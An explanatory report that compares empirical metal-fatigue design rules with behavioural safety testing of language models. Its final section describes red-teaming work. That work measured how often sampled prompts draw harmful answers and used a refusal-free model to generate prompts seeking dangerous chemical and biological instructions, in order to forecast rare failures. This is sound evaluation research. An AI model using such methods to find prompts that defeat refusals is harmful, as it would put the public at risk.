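# Can AI safety rely on empirical design rules before AI is understood? The case of metal fatigue

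## The question and the terms it needs

Metal fatigue is the cracking and fracture of a metal under repeated loads, each too small to break it alone. It became a pressing problem on the railways of the 1840s, when axles that had run soundly for years began to snap without warning. Engineers have since learned to build axles, bridges and aircraft that resist it. For most of that time they relied on test results, experience and safety margins, because nobody could use what happens inside the metal to calculate how long a part would last. The developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a comparable position today, because they can measure what their systems do far better than they can explain it. The history of fatigue can help answer whether such measurements can make AI safe before anyone understands how it works inside.

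Early in that history, engineers made axles safer while many of them believed something false about why axles broke. In May 1842 a locomotive axle failed on the line between Paris and Versailles, and at least 55 passengers died, according to the University of Kiel. Within weeks, Charles Hood argued in *On some peculiar Changes in the Internal Structure of Iron* (1842) that vibration, helped by heat and magnetism, turned the tough fibres of good wrought iron into brittle crystals. Every broken railway axle he knew of looked crystalline at the break, and a bar of tough iron had fallen to pieces after long tapping with small hammers and looked crystalline throughout. But solid iron consists of crystals from the start, and a break that happens without stretching leaves them visible.

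William Rankine (1843), in *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals*, doubted the theory almost at once. He picked five axles from a large collection that had broken after two to four years of running. Each had failed where the journal, the part that turns in the bearing, met the thicker body of the axle. A smooth fissure, on average half an inch deep, ran all round the neck there, and the iron was still fibrous. The crack had grown inward until the sound metal left in the middle could not withstand the shocks. Rankine proposed forging a gentle curve at the shoulder in place of the abrupt step. In a trial, axle ends made this way withstood five to eight hammer blows, while ordinary ends broke at the first.

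A few heavy blows poorly imitate years of small loads, and part of Rankine's own reasoning, about fibres and vibrating molecules, was also wrong. His remedy was still sound, because an abrupt step concentrates stress. But crystallization remained the conventional wisdom for the rest of the century, as Petroski (2007) recounts in *Why Things Break*. Only microscope work ended that belief, by 1903 according to James (2014).

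The false theory did little harm to the repairs. Frederick Braithwaite (1854), in *On the Fatigue and consequent Fracture of Metals*, brought the word "fatigue" into English engineering, crediting a colleague, Joshua Field, with suggesting it. He still thought that the metal's structure had changed at every such fracture. One of his cases concerned the cast-iron cranks of a brewery's pumps. The first crank broke after the brewery lowered the pumps by 20 feet, which raised the pressure on the pistons. Another broke after the brewery raised the reservoir, and a third after it lowered the pumps again. Braithwaite installed stronger cranks, with an allowance for further lowering, and they ran night and day for more than twelve years without an accident. Noticing that the cranks broke after their load increased was enough for this repair, even though he was wrong about the iron.

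In 1870, August Wöhler, the Prussian railway engineer whose experiments founded the systematic study of fatigue, wrote of a period when people blamed axle failures on crystallization, the earth's magnetism and "other dark notions" (quoted in Schütz, 1996, *A History of Fatigue*). He wrote that once they accepted that the axles had simply been too weak, they soon found the loads responsible.

*Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century* (Schijve, 2003) reviews the modern account of fatigue. Metal consists of many small crystals in which the atoms sit in regular layers. Under load, some of these layers slide over one another, even when the part as a whole springs back to its shape. This sliding, called slip, does not reverse exactly when the load does, partly because the metal hardens as it deforms and partly because air reacts with the freshly exposed surface. Over many cycles,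 slip gathers in narrow bands, usually at the surface, and a microscopic crack starts there. Each further cycle can lengthen the crack a little. On some fracture surfaces, an electron microscope shows one fine line, called a striation, for each load cycle. Eventually the remaining metal is too weak to carry the load, and the part breaks suddenly, with no visible bending beforehand to give warning.

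### What developers can and cannot see in a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. To calculate the probabilities, it uses a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

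An algorithm sets those numbers during training. In the first stage, it runs the network on vast amounts of text, compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A second stage adjusts them further, using examples of instructions carried out properly and people's judgements of which answers are better. The resulting model mostly does as users ask. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse to help forge a prescription" at either stage. Any refusal comes from the combined effect of the parameters, and the surest way to find out whether the model will refuse a request is to make the request.

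Its developers have a perfect copy of all this and can read every parameter and rerun every step. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives several reasons why this access does not amount to an explanation. Networks have millions to trillions of parameters, which control functions nested inside one another. They often learn to detect things that people have no name for. When a model behaves strikingly, researchers frequently cannot tell whether the cause is single units, the interaction of layers, the training algorithm or the data. Rankine could see far less of the inside of an axle, but he could recognize a crack.

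In this report, *mechanistic understanding* means knowledge of the internal process that produces a behaviour or failure, good enough to predict untested cases. The ability to predict untested cases is the most important part of the definition. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. Such a classifier would score well on a test set full of pastures. Someone who knew that it relied on the grass could predict that it would do worse on beaches without testing it on beach photographs. *Interpretability* is the research that tries to supply this knowledge by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Its results so far are partial.

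A *behavioural evaluation*, by contrast, assesses a model only by what it outputs or does. The test set of cow pictures is one example. Another is sending a model a thousand requests for forged prescriptions and counting how many it grants. An *empirical design rule* is a rule for safe design that engineers derive from test results and experience rather than from how failure happens inside the system. Braithwaite's stronger cranks are a crude example. For AI, such rules would naturally produce a *behavioural safety envelope*, the range of uses and conditions within which tests show, with a margin, that a system's failure rate is acceptable. For example, tests might show that a model answering billing questions in English, with no power to move money, gives a harmful reply less often than some stated limit. The envelope would not cover the same model in another language or with access to the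 accounts.

### Three levels of knowledge

"Understanding fatigue" can mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Fitted curves are the least demanding. An engineer loads many specimens until they break, plots stress against the number of cycles each one survived, and draws a line through the points. The line gives a life for each stress but does not explain it. Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, write that research after the earliest axle accidents produced a "phenomenological understanding", meaning orderly knowledge of how a thing behaves without an account of the underlying process. The work was slow. Moore and Kommers (1921), in *An Investigation of the Fatigue of Metals*, were still running steel specimens through as many as 100 million reversals of load, chiefly to find out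 whether ordinary measures of strength and hardness were clearly related to fatigue resistance.

Mid-scale theory treats the crack as an object with a length and leaves the atoms out. In 1957 George Irwin described the stress around a crack's tip with a single quantity, the stress intensity factor $K$. In the form that Schijve gives,

$$K = \beta S\sqrt{\pi a},$$

where $S$ is the stress on the part, $a$ the length of the crack and $\beta$ a number that depends on the geometry. Four years later Paul Paris and two colleagues found that the growth of a crack per load cycle, $da/dN$, depends on how far $K$ swings during the cycle. The relation that grew out of their results is

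$$\frac{da}{dN} = C(\Delta K)^m.$$

An engineer who has found a crack can use this to estimate how many cycles remain. The theory still includes a curve fitted to tests on the material, and Schijve remarks that the curve's constants, $C$ and $m$, are hard to connect with the material's physical properties. But one set of measurements now applies to cracks of many lengths in parts of many shapes.

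Microscopic theory explains fatigue through slip and its causes. James Ewing and J. C. W. Humfrey saw slip bands on fatigued specimens in 1903. In 1934 Michael Polanyi proposed a theory of dislocations, line-like faults in a crystal whose movement produces slip, and in 1939 Egon Orowan applied it to fatigue. Orowan proposed that the metal hardens locally until it can deform no further and then cracks. Cracks would then advance in jumps, with pauses while the metal hardens. In the late 1950s, when aircraft had been flying for half a century, researchers found striations that showed cracks growing cycle by cycle, and Orowan's model lost its credibility.

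Engineers did not reach these levels in order of depth. They had numbers from fatigue tests by 1870 and a first look at slip in 1903, but the crack-growth relation came only in the 1960s, and nobody derived it from dislocations. Designers also always used some insight into causes. Schijve insists that a designer cannot simply trust an equation, because the physical model behind it may not fit the case in hand, and he values qualitative understanding even where exact calculation is impossible. Rankine's description of the fissure gave engineers a modest understanding of this kind, which helped them know where to look.

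The gaps in AI are in different places. At the lowest level, developers know every operation in the network exactly. They also have good fitted curves, the best known of which are the scaling laws. These relate a model's average prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, and they have held across many orders of magnitude. But they predict only an average, so a developer cannot use them to tell whether a model will deceive a user. Researchers understand less about what lies between the individual operations and the fitted curves. Nguyen complains that deep learning, the branch of AI built on large neural networks, has no settled level of description comparable to the cell or the molecule, at which researchers could ask a question and expect to answer it.

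### The "alchemy" dispute

AI researchers have already argued over whether it matters that they don't understand why their methods work. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, accepting an award at the machine-learning conference NIPS for earlier work with Benjamin Recht, said that the field had become alchemy, a collection of tricks that work well but that nobody can explain. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, disagreed. LeCun (2017), in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, answered that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the airplane preceded aerodynamics. He compared criticising the field for lacking a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines decades after Watt built his.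 LeCun also thought this attitude had done real damage, because researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years over their lack of mathematical guarantees, despite ample evidence that they worked.

The history of fatigue mostly supports LeCun, since railways could not have waited until dislocations were understood. But his reply took Rahimi to be asking for theory, which was at most half of the request. Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote in a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy*, that by rigour they chiefly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They objected to people trying things until a benchmark score went up, and considered "because it worked" a justification of last resort. They wanted controlled experiments like those of a physicist. They also worried that practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual training algorithm works on it. A better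 algorithm can then give worse results on new data, and nobody knows which feature of the original arrangement made it succeed. They conceded that one of their examples of unstable training was an ordinary software bug.

That is close to Wöhler's position. He had no theory of what happened inside the iron, but he had machines that applied known loads to plain and notched specimens, and he counted the load cycles. LeCun had compared the insistence on provable methods to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post, accepts his point where the aim is practical, but adds that anyone who wants to learn the terrain does well to start where it is lit, that is, with cases that are easy to study, such as a plain iron bar in a testing machine.

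Neither side was arguing mainly about safety, and LeCun's examples cannot settle that question. When a machine works before its theory exists, we know only that it works under the conditions in which people have used it so far. Petroski's account of the Dee Bridge at Chester shows that such a record can be a poor guide to safety when the conditions change. From about 1830, railways built bridges from cast-iron beams trussed with wrought-iron rods. These bridges were reliable, so engineers used the design for longer and longer spans, with less and less strength in reserve. The Dee Bridge, with girders almost 100 feet long, was the longest of its type. In 1847 it broke under a train and five people died. The inquest jury feared that a hundred or so similar bridges were also unsafe. Investigators still disagree about the cause, and one recent theory is a fatigue crack that began at a decorative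 moulding, but on any of the theories the good record came from shorter bridges with more strength in reserve.

Nguyen draws a stricter conclusion for AI. He argues that testing in most engineering rests on prior understanding, whereas in AI testing "substitutes for it". He accepts this for making systems more capable, but not for alignment, the effort to make AI act on the values of its designers or for the benefit of people generally. Alignment concerns what a system must not do, including in conditions unlike those of its training, and he holds that good benchmark results cannot show that the system will avoid it. A railway engineer might reply that an axle must not break either, and that Wöhler's successors achieved this mostly by testing.

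Whether the reply succeeds depends on which conditions made empirical rules reliable for metal and whether AI meets them. No published work seems to have made that comparison point by point, so the parallels between metal and AI are this report's own, not those of the engineers and AI researchers whose findings it draws on. Some of the conditions are easy to overlook because metal meets them without any effort by the engineer. A test specimen has to resemble the part in service closely enough to stand in for it, an assumption engineers call the similarity principle. Someone has to know what loads the part will bear. And being tested must not make the part behave better than it would in service, which is not a concern with an axle.

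## How load tests replaced a theory of metal fatigue

Wöhler began by measuring the loads on railway axles in service. His reports of 1858 and 1860, which Schütz describes, record how far the axles of freight and passenger cars bent on journeys between Breslau, Frankfurt an der Oder and Berlin, over 22,000 kilometres in all. Levers moved a scriber, which scratched the largest deflection of each trip into a zinc plate. To convert deflections into forces, Wöhler bent an axle and measured the force needed with a dynamometer attached to the rims of its wheels. The largest bending forces in service were 1.33 times those from the axle's load at rest.

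Wöhler then estimated that such severe bends happened less than once a mile, and that the journals would wear out after about 200,000 miles. An axle that could survive 200,000 bends of the largest size would therefore be safe for its whole life. This was a bold simplification. With wheels a metre across, an axle turns about 100 million times in 200,000 miles, and Wöhler ignored nearly all of those turns because they bent it less. (Engineers now estimate the combined damage from large and small loads with a formula called Miner's rule.) He had no fatigue tests to consult yet, so he had to estimate the load that an axle would survive 200,000 times, which he put at about 6,800 kilograms.

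Wöhler's tests, which he published from 1860 onwards, replaced that estimate with measurements. His first machine turned an axle while bending it. Each point on the axle's surface was stretched at one moment and squeezed half a turn later, so every revolution was a complete load cycle, as it is under a train. The machine ran very slowly, and Wöhler designed others that pulled, bent or twisted notched and smooth specimens.

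Wöhler's final report of 1870 contained the conclusions that engineers call Wöhler's laws. Among them, he found that fatigue depends most on the stress amplitude, meaning how far the stress swings to either side of its average. He also found that a higher maximum stress reduces the amplitude that the metal can stand. James adds that Wöhler observed a *fatigue limit* in steel, a stress below which specimens seemed to last indefinitely. The limit appeared among specimens that lasted more than about 500,000 cycles.

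Wöhler turned these findings into rules for designers. A connecting rod, which is both pushed and pulled, had to be 1.8 times as strong as a roof beam that is only pulled. Riveted and keyed joints needed their own tests, because his results for sharply notched specimens had shown that figures for smooth bars did not apply to them. If an axle's worst stresses came when it crossed switches in the track, a designer who knew how many switches it would cross could allow a higher stress than for a part that had to last indefinitely. According to Schütz, engineers still set the allowable stresses in railway axles roughly by the number of switches.

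### From tables to an equation

Wöhler printed his results as tables. His successor in Berlin, Spangenberg, plotted them as curves of stress ($S$) against cycles to failure ($N$), now called S-N curves or Wöhler curves. In 1910 the American engineer O. H. Basquin put both quantities on logarithmic scales and found that the sloping part of the curve became a straight line. He took most of his numbers from Wöhler's tests, by then about half a century old. In the form that Schijve gives, Basquin's relation is

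$$S^k N = \text{constant},$$

where $S$ is the stress amplitude and $k$ is a number that engineers fit to the tests. Suppose that $k$ is 5 and that a part lasts 1,000,000 cycles at 200 megapascals (MPa, a unit of stress). At 160 MPa its life would be

$$N = 1{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\frac{200}{160}\right)^5 \approx 3{,}050{,}000 \text{ cycles}.$$

Reducing the stress by a fifth has tripled the part's life. The life is just as sensitive to errors in the estimated load. If the stress in service turns out to be 220 MPa instead of 200, the part lasts only about 620,000 cycles. Wöhler's measurements of loads in service, recorded as scratches on zinc, therefore mattered as much as his testing machines.

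Every fatigue laboratory finds that apparently identical specimens last for very different times, and the same arithmetic makes this less of a problem. Moore and Kommers noticed that the life of their steels varied considerably at a given stress, but the stress that gave a particular life varied little. With $k$ at 5, a threefold difference in life corresponds to a difference of only about 25 per cent in stress. This helps designers, because they usually choose the stress.

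The relation includes nothing about what happens inside the metal. Moore and Kommers wrote that its supporters, Basquin among them, recommended it as "a safe viewpoint for designers", not as an exact law. The relation does depend on stress being a good measure of a load's severity. Because all the loads lie on one scale, an engineer can break specimens quickly at high stress and estimate how long others will last at somewhat lower stress. Requests to a language model have no comparable scale. A rude or alarming request is not reliably more likely to produce a bad answer than a polite one.

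### A safe region with an odd history

Most parts carry a steady load as well as a varying one. A bridge member bears the weight of the bridge all day and the weight of a train for a few seconds. Engineers therefore describe each load cycle by two numbers, the mean stress $S_m$ and the amplitude $S_a$. The usual rule for combining them is the Goodman line:

$$\frac{S_a}{S_e} + \frac{S_m}{S_u} = 1.$$

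Here $S_e$ is the fatigue limit when the mean stress is zero, and $S_u$ is the stress that breaks the metal in a single pull. If $S_e$ is 200 MPa and $S_u$ is 500 MPa, a mean stress of 100 MPa reduces the largest permissible amplitude by a fifth, to 160 MPa. The stress may then swing between 260 MPa of tension and 60 MPa of compression.

On a graph of $S_a$ against $S_m$, the line and the two axes form a triangle, and the designer treats every combination inside it as safe. Drawing this safe envelope takes only two measured numbers, and it covers countless combinations that nobody has tested. A safe envelope for a language model's behaviour would need boundaries along dimensions such as the language of a conversation or the accounts the model can access, and it is not obvious what units those have.

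The Goodman line did not come from fatigue tests. *Constant life diagrams* (Sendeckyj, 2001) traces two separate traditions among nineteenth-century bridge engineers. In one, engineers fitted formulas to Wöhler's data. W. Gerber drew a parabola through the data, and the Bavarian government adopted his specifications for railway bridges in 1872. For the steel in the example, Gerber's parabola permits an amplitude of 192 MPa, well above the Goodman line. Later data showed that such parabolas were neither accurate nor conservative enough.

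The other tradition, the "dynamic theory", was about impact. A load that arrives suddenly strains a bar about twice as much as the same load laid on gently. Its supporters treated the varying part of every load as sudden and counted it double, so that a member was safe as long as

$$S_{\min} + 2(S_{\max} - S_{\min}) \le S_u.$$

In terms of mean and amplitude, the boundary becomes $S_a = \tfrac{1}{3}S_u(1 - S_m/S_u)$. This is a straight line whose amplitude at zero mean stress is a third of the breaking strength, regardless of fatigue test results. In the example it gives 133 MPa. T. Claxton Fidler published the theory for bridge design in 1877, and John Goodman recommended it in a popular textbook of 1899 because it was simple, easy to remember and at least as good as the alternatives. Its early proponents doubted Wöhler's results and thought them useless for design. Sendeckyj infers that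 they did not believe in fatigue at all.

In 1917 B. P. Haigh kept the straight line but replaced the theoretical value, one third of the tensile strength, with the measured fatigue limit. Later writers named the result after Goodman. The height of the standard envelope therefore comes from fatigue data, although people who rejected that data were the first to propose its shape.

The line usually errs on the safe side, but not always, so its origin matters. Furuya, Hirukawa and Takeuchi (2019), in *Gigacycle fatigue in high strength steels*, write that real strengths generally lie well above it, and that high-strength steels stay above it even at very long lives. But the strength of Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy common in the fans and compressors of jet engines, agrees with the line at 10 million cycles and falls below it at a billion when the mean stress is tensile. Nobody knows why, although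 Furuya and colleagues suspect twinning, a kind of crystal deformation. An engineer who checked the line at 10 million cycles would have found that it held, but a part designed with it could still have been unsafe at a billion.

### Why a specimen can speak for an axle

A fatigue test destroys the part being tested, so the axles used on trains are never the ones that were tested. The test is useful only because of what Schijve calls the similarity principle: "Similar conditions, applied to similar systems, should produce the same consequences." He points out that nobody needs to understand the mechanism of fatigue to use the principle. If the metal at the bottom of a notch goes through the same stress cycle as a smooth specimen of the same material, then whatever the mechanism, a crack should start in both after the same number of cycles.

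In 1898 Kirsch calculated that a round hole in a wide plate triples the stress at its edge. By the similarity principle, the plate's fatigue limit should be a third of a smooth specimen's. Heinz Neuber, who published a famous book of such calculations in 1937, was disappointed to find that notches in steel reduced the fatigue limit by much less than his figures implied. Schijve explains that the metal at a notch is not similar enough to the metal in a smooth specimen. The peak stress acts on a large volume and surface in a smooth specimen but on very little of either at a notch, which leaves fewer places for a crack to start. The two surfaces may also differ in roughness, because machinists cut them in different ways.

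Engineers dealt with this by fitting more formulas, which included the radius of the notch. August Thum, who ran a large fatigue laboratory in Darmstadt, introduced a correction factor for notches and called it a "crutch". Schütz notes that engineers have to determine this factor anew for each case, because it is not a property of the material, and that doing so takes the same tests the factor was supposed to make unnecessary. Thum therefore went back to testing whole components. Schijve sees no hope of predicting the life of welded and riveted joints from smooth specimens, because the joints are too complicated, so engineers rely on tests of similar joints.

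Even changing the testing machine can change the result. Moore and Kommers tested one chrome-nickel steel, with one heat treatment, on three machines and found fatigue limits of 68,000, 61,000 and 52,000 pounds per square inch. They attributed the two lower figures to sharper changes of diameter in the specimens, and the lowest also to vibrating machine parts that added to the load.

Size matters as well, and ignoring it is dangerous because tests on small specimens can overstate the strength of larger parts. Furuya and colleagues tested a spring steel and found that specimens 7 millimetres thick were distinctly weaker than specimens 3 millimetres thick. The larger specimens contained more inclusions, small foreign particles left over from steelmaking, and so were more likely to contain a big one where a crack could start. They conclude that for such steels an S-N curve from small specimens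 cannot be used to design real components.

Developers can deploy an exact copy of the language model they tested, whereas no two axles are identical. The only doubt about applying the test results to the deployed model is therefore whether the test conditions were similar enough to those in service. James regards this similarity as the key requirement for metal too. He writes that the S-N method still works well for crankshafts and connecting rods, provided that the test conditions closely match those in service.

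### What ten million cycles can prove

An engine running at 3,000 revolutions a minute completes 10 million turns in about 56 hours. Designers want a stress below which parts like its crankshaft never break, and the fatigue limit seemed to be one. When Moore and Kommers plotted their test results on logarithmic scales, the points for each steel followed a sloping line that abruptly turned level, always before 10 million cycles. The line stayed level to 100 million cycles, where the tests ended.

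A specimen that hasn't broken when the test ends shows only that its life at that stress is longer than the test. Any claim about longer lives is extrapolation. Moore and Kommers saw that the choice of axis could hide this. Some engineers plotted stress against $1/N$, which put an infinite life at zero, very close to the last measurement, even though an infinite number of cycles lay between them. Moore and Kommers based their own confidence in the extrapolation on how sharply the curve bent and on the separate observation that specimens began to warm up noticeably at about the same stress.

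W. J. Putnam and J. W. Harsch, who carried out the temperature tests, found that most steels also began to warm very slightly at a stress considerably below the measured limit. They thought it conceivable that this lower stress was the true limit, and that tests running to billions of cycles would bring the measured limit down to it. They had no way to run such long tests. At 100 cycles a second, a billion cycles take three to four months.

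In 1983, according to *Titanium Alloy Materials with Very High Cycle Fatigue*, engineers at the Japanese firm Komatsu reported an S-N curve for a surface-hardened steel that levelled off and then dropped again. A team at Brown Boveri in Switzerland found a similar second drop in a titanium alloy, after a billion cycles. Machines that vibrate specimens 20,000 times a second have since cut a billion-cycle test to a day. To check that the speed did not distort their results, Furuya and colleagues ran ordinary tests at 100 cycles a second for three years.

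The evidence is mixed on whether any metal can endure unlimited load cycles. Bathias (1999) concluded in *There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials* that none can. Jeddi and Palin-Luc (2018), in *A review about the effects of structural and operational factors*, divide steels by tensile strength, the stress that breaks them in a single pull. In steels above roughly 1,100 MPa, fatigue strength drops by 50 to 200 MPa between a million and a billion cycles. In weaker steels it drops by less than 50 MPa, which is within the normal scatter, and it can stay level for as long as anyone has tested. Jeddi and Palin-Luc add that nobody can guarantee such a specimen would survive 100 billion cycles.

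In *Fatigue limit in very high cycle fatigue of high-strength steel*, Furuya tested three specimens of one such steel past 10 billion cycles. He stopped one at about 50 billion, and the other two reached 100 billion unbroken after about two months each. He takes this as evidence of a new fatigue limit, lower than the old one. He may well be right, but the same kind of argument failed when it was based on tests to 10 million cycles, and this one rests on only three specimens.

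The late failures start from cracks inside the metal, while failures at ordinary lives start from cracks at the surface. The fatigue limit is roughly the stress at which tiny surface cracks stop growing, often because they meet the boundary of a crystal. In strong steels, cracks also grow from inclusions below the surface, but so slowly that they need hundreds of millions of cycles to matter. Furuya and colleagues describe two S-N curves, one for each process, with the part breaking by whichever comes first. A test that stops at 10 million cycles measures only the surface curve. Jeddi and Palin-Luc cite a result that supports this explanation, in which the curve for a high-strength steel made without inclusions stayed level from 2 million to a billion cycles.

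The change of process also meant that a common rule of thumb failed for the strongest steels. For many steels, the fatigue limit is a fixed fraction of the strength in a single pull. *Fatigue Limit Doubling in High-Strength Martensitic Steel through Crack Embryo Engineering* puts the fraction at 0.42 for loads that rise from zero and return to it. Above a strength of about 1,400 MPa, however, stronger steel has the same fatigue limit or a lower one. A designer could not have learned this from data on weaker steels. Using the rule, he would have expected a 2,000 MPa steel to have a fatigue limit of 840 MPa, when the actual limit is at best about 590 MPa.

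Bathias proposed replacing the fatigue limit with the stress that a metal survives for a stated number of cycles. Part of the industry has moved that way. The American programme for the structural integrity of military engines now requires every engine component to last at least a billion cycles, according to *Life Prediction Model for High-Cycle and Very-High-Cycle Fatigue of Ti-6Al-4V Titanium Alloy*. Yet the international standard for analysing fatigue tests still assumes that the curve of stress against life is level beyond 10 million cycles, as *Investigation of the mechanical work during ultrasonic fatigue loading* points out. *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* (2022) notes that such a curve can still give valid estimates, whether or not a true limit exists, as long as it fits the data well and nobody extends it to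 stresses outside the tests.

### How much the designers understood

Knowledge of the metal's interior came long after the first design rules. Bavaria had been building bridges to rules based on Wöhler's numbers for three decades when Ewing and Humfrey saw slip bands in 1903. Basquin's equation and Haigh's line were both in print before anyone had proposed dislocations. Physicists did not publish detailed models of how moving dislocations might start a crack until the late 1950s. Alan Cottrell and Derek Hull suggested that slip in two crossing directions squeezes thin ridges out of the surface and leaves crevices beside them, and Nevill Mott offered a different account based on missing atoms in the crystal. Designers could not get a value for $k$ or for the fatigue limit from these models, so they still had to measure both. Schijve thinks it is an illusion to hope that a quick physical measurement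 will make the long tests unnecessary.

The designers did have some theory. Stress, the $S$ in an S-N curve, cannot be seen, so Wöhler calculated it from the measured forces and the diameter of the axle, using the mathematics of elastic bending. He also knew that notches were dangerous, and he had watched hardly visible cracks in cast-steel axles grow 20 millimetres or more over several years of service. But he and his successors could not explain how the cracks began.

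Fidler and Goodman produced a usable rule even though their explanation was entirely wrong. This contradicts Schijve's claim, taken literally, that fatigue predictions are "inconceivable" without some satisfactory understanding. His more modest point, that a designer cannot simply trust an equation, is harder to dismiss. Anyone applying the similarity principle has to decide which differences between the test and the part matter, and the principle is no help with that.

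The very long tests give mixed evidence for this view. Longer testing exposed the late failures, which microscopic theory had not predicted, although dislocation models had existed for a quarter of a century by 1983. But once engineers knew that the cracks began at inclusions, they could work out things they could not have learned from the curves alone. For example, hardening the surface by blasting it with small shot, a standard remedy at ordinary lives, did not help one bearing steel at very long ones, because the cracks were starting deep inside. Yukitaka Murakami and colleagues also proposed estimating the size of the largest inclusion a part is likely to contain and calculating the part's strength from that, instead of testing every component at full size. The formula still needs work at a billion cycles, but it addresses the size effect that makes the small-specimen curve unsafe.

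## Predicting rare AI failures from small tests

Small tests can make a language model look safer than it is, much as small specimens can make a steel look stronger than it is. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users may send it billions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

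The closest AI counterpart of an S-N curve is in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), written mainly by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Jones, Tong and colleagues measure a few hundred prompts, fit a straight line to the worst of them, and extend the line to predict the worst prompt among tens of thousands.

### How close a prompt comes to failure

Engineers can rank loads by stress before applying them. Nobody can rank prompts in a similar way before sending them, but Jones and colleagues use a scale that works afterwards. A language model picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and dangerous instructions on the next. The *elicitation probability* $p$ is the chance that a given prompt makes the model produce a particular unwanted behaviour. If $p$ is one in a thousand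 for one prompt and one in a billion for another, the model will nearly always pass a test that samples a single answer to either, even though the first prompt is much more likely to produce the behaviour.

Such near misses are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 per cent.

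Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. If the unwanted behaviour is one particular sentence, however, a developer can calculate its probability $p$ without sampling, even if $p$ is only one in a million. The model calculates a probability for each token of the sentence in turn, and multiplying these probabilities gives $p$.

Jones and colleagues convert each $p$ into a score,

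$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, $-\log p$ falls from infinity to 0, and $\psi$ rises from minus infinity to plus infinity. A straight line drawn through the scores can thus continue as far as anyone likes without ever predicting a probability above 1.

### Extending the line

Let $G(\psi)$ be the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the most dangerous prompts the logarithm of this fraction falls along a straight line,

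$$\log G(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative because fewer prompts reach the higher scores. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the test gives $a$ and $b$. In a test of 1,000 prompts, those ten run from roughly the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000.

Now let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts. By definition $G(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so

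$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues print the last equation with $-b$ in place of $+b$. This appears to be a slip, since the printed equation does not follow from the step before it, and Schwarzer and Niekum use the plus sign. The printed version would give absurd forecasts, such as 0.99 instead of 0.002 in the example below.

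Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a $p$ of 0.000001 and the worst in 1,000 has a $p$ of 0.0001. Then a tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks $-\log p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks $-\log p$ by a third of its current value.

| Prompts | $-\log p$ of the worst | Score $\psi$ | $p$ of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
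| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

A developer whose test prompts each had at most a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding would learn to expect that, among a million prompts, one would succeed about once in 15 tries.

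The algebra turns out to be Basquin's. Writing $L$ for the $-\log p$ of the worst prompt and $k$ for $-a$, the forecast becomes

$$L^k n = \text{constant},$$

which has the same form as $S^k N = \text{constant}$. In the example $k$ is about 5.7. The resemblance is only partly physical, though. Each load cycle can lengthen a crack, whereas answering a prompt leaves the model's parameters as they were. The number of prompts matters only because a larger collection is more likely to include a bad one. In this respect the forecast is closer to Murakami's estimate of the largest inclusion in a piece of steel.

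Jones and colleagues found that many prompts can pose a high risk together even when each one is nearly harmless. If each of a million prompts has a $p$ of one in a million, trying each once gives a 63 per cent chance of producing the behaviour at least once. They call this chance the aggregate risk and forecast it from the same line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each substance, and they discarded prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, then measured it. This forecast used only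 the highest scores in the evaluation set. For comparison, they made a second forecast by fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

The straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50, and the bell-curve forecasts by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time and the bell-curve forecasts 72 per cent, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance. When the test grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, the straight line's average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten to 1.3, while the bell curve's hardly improved.

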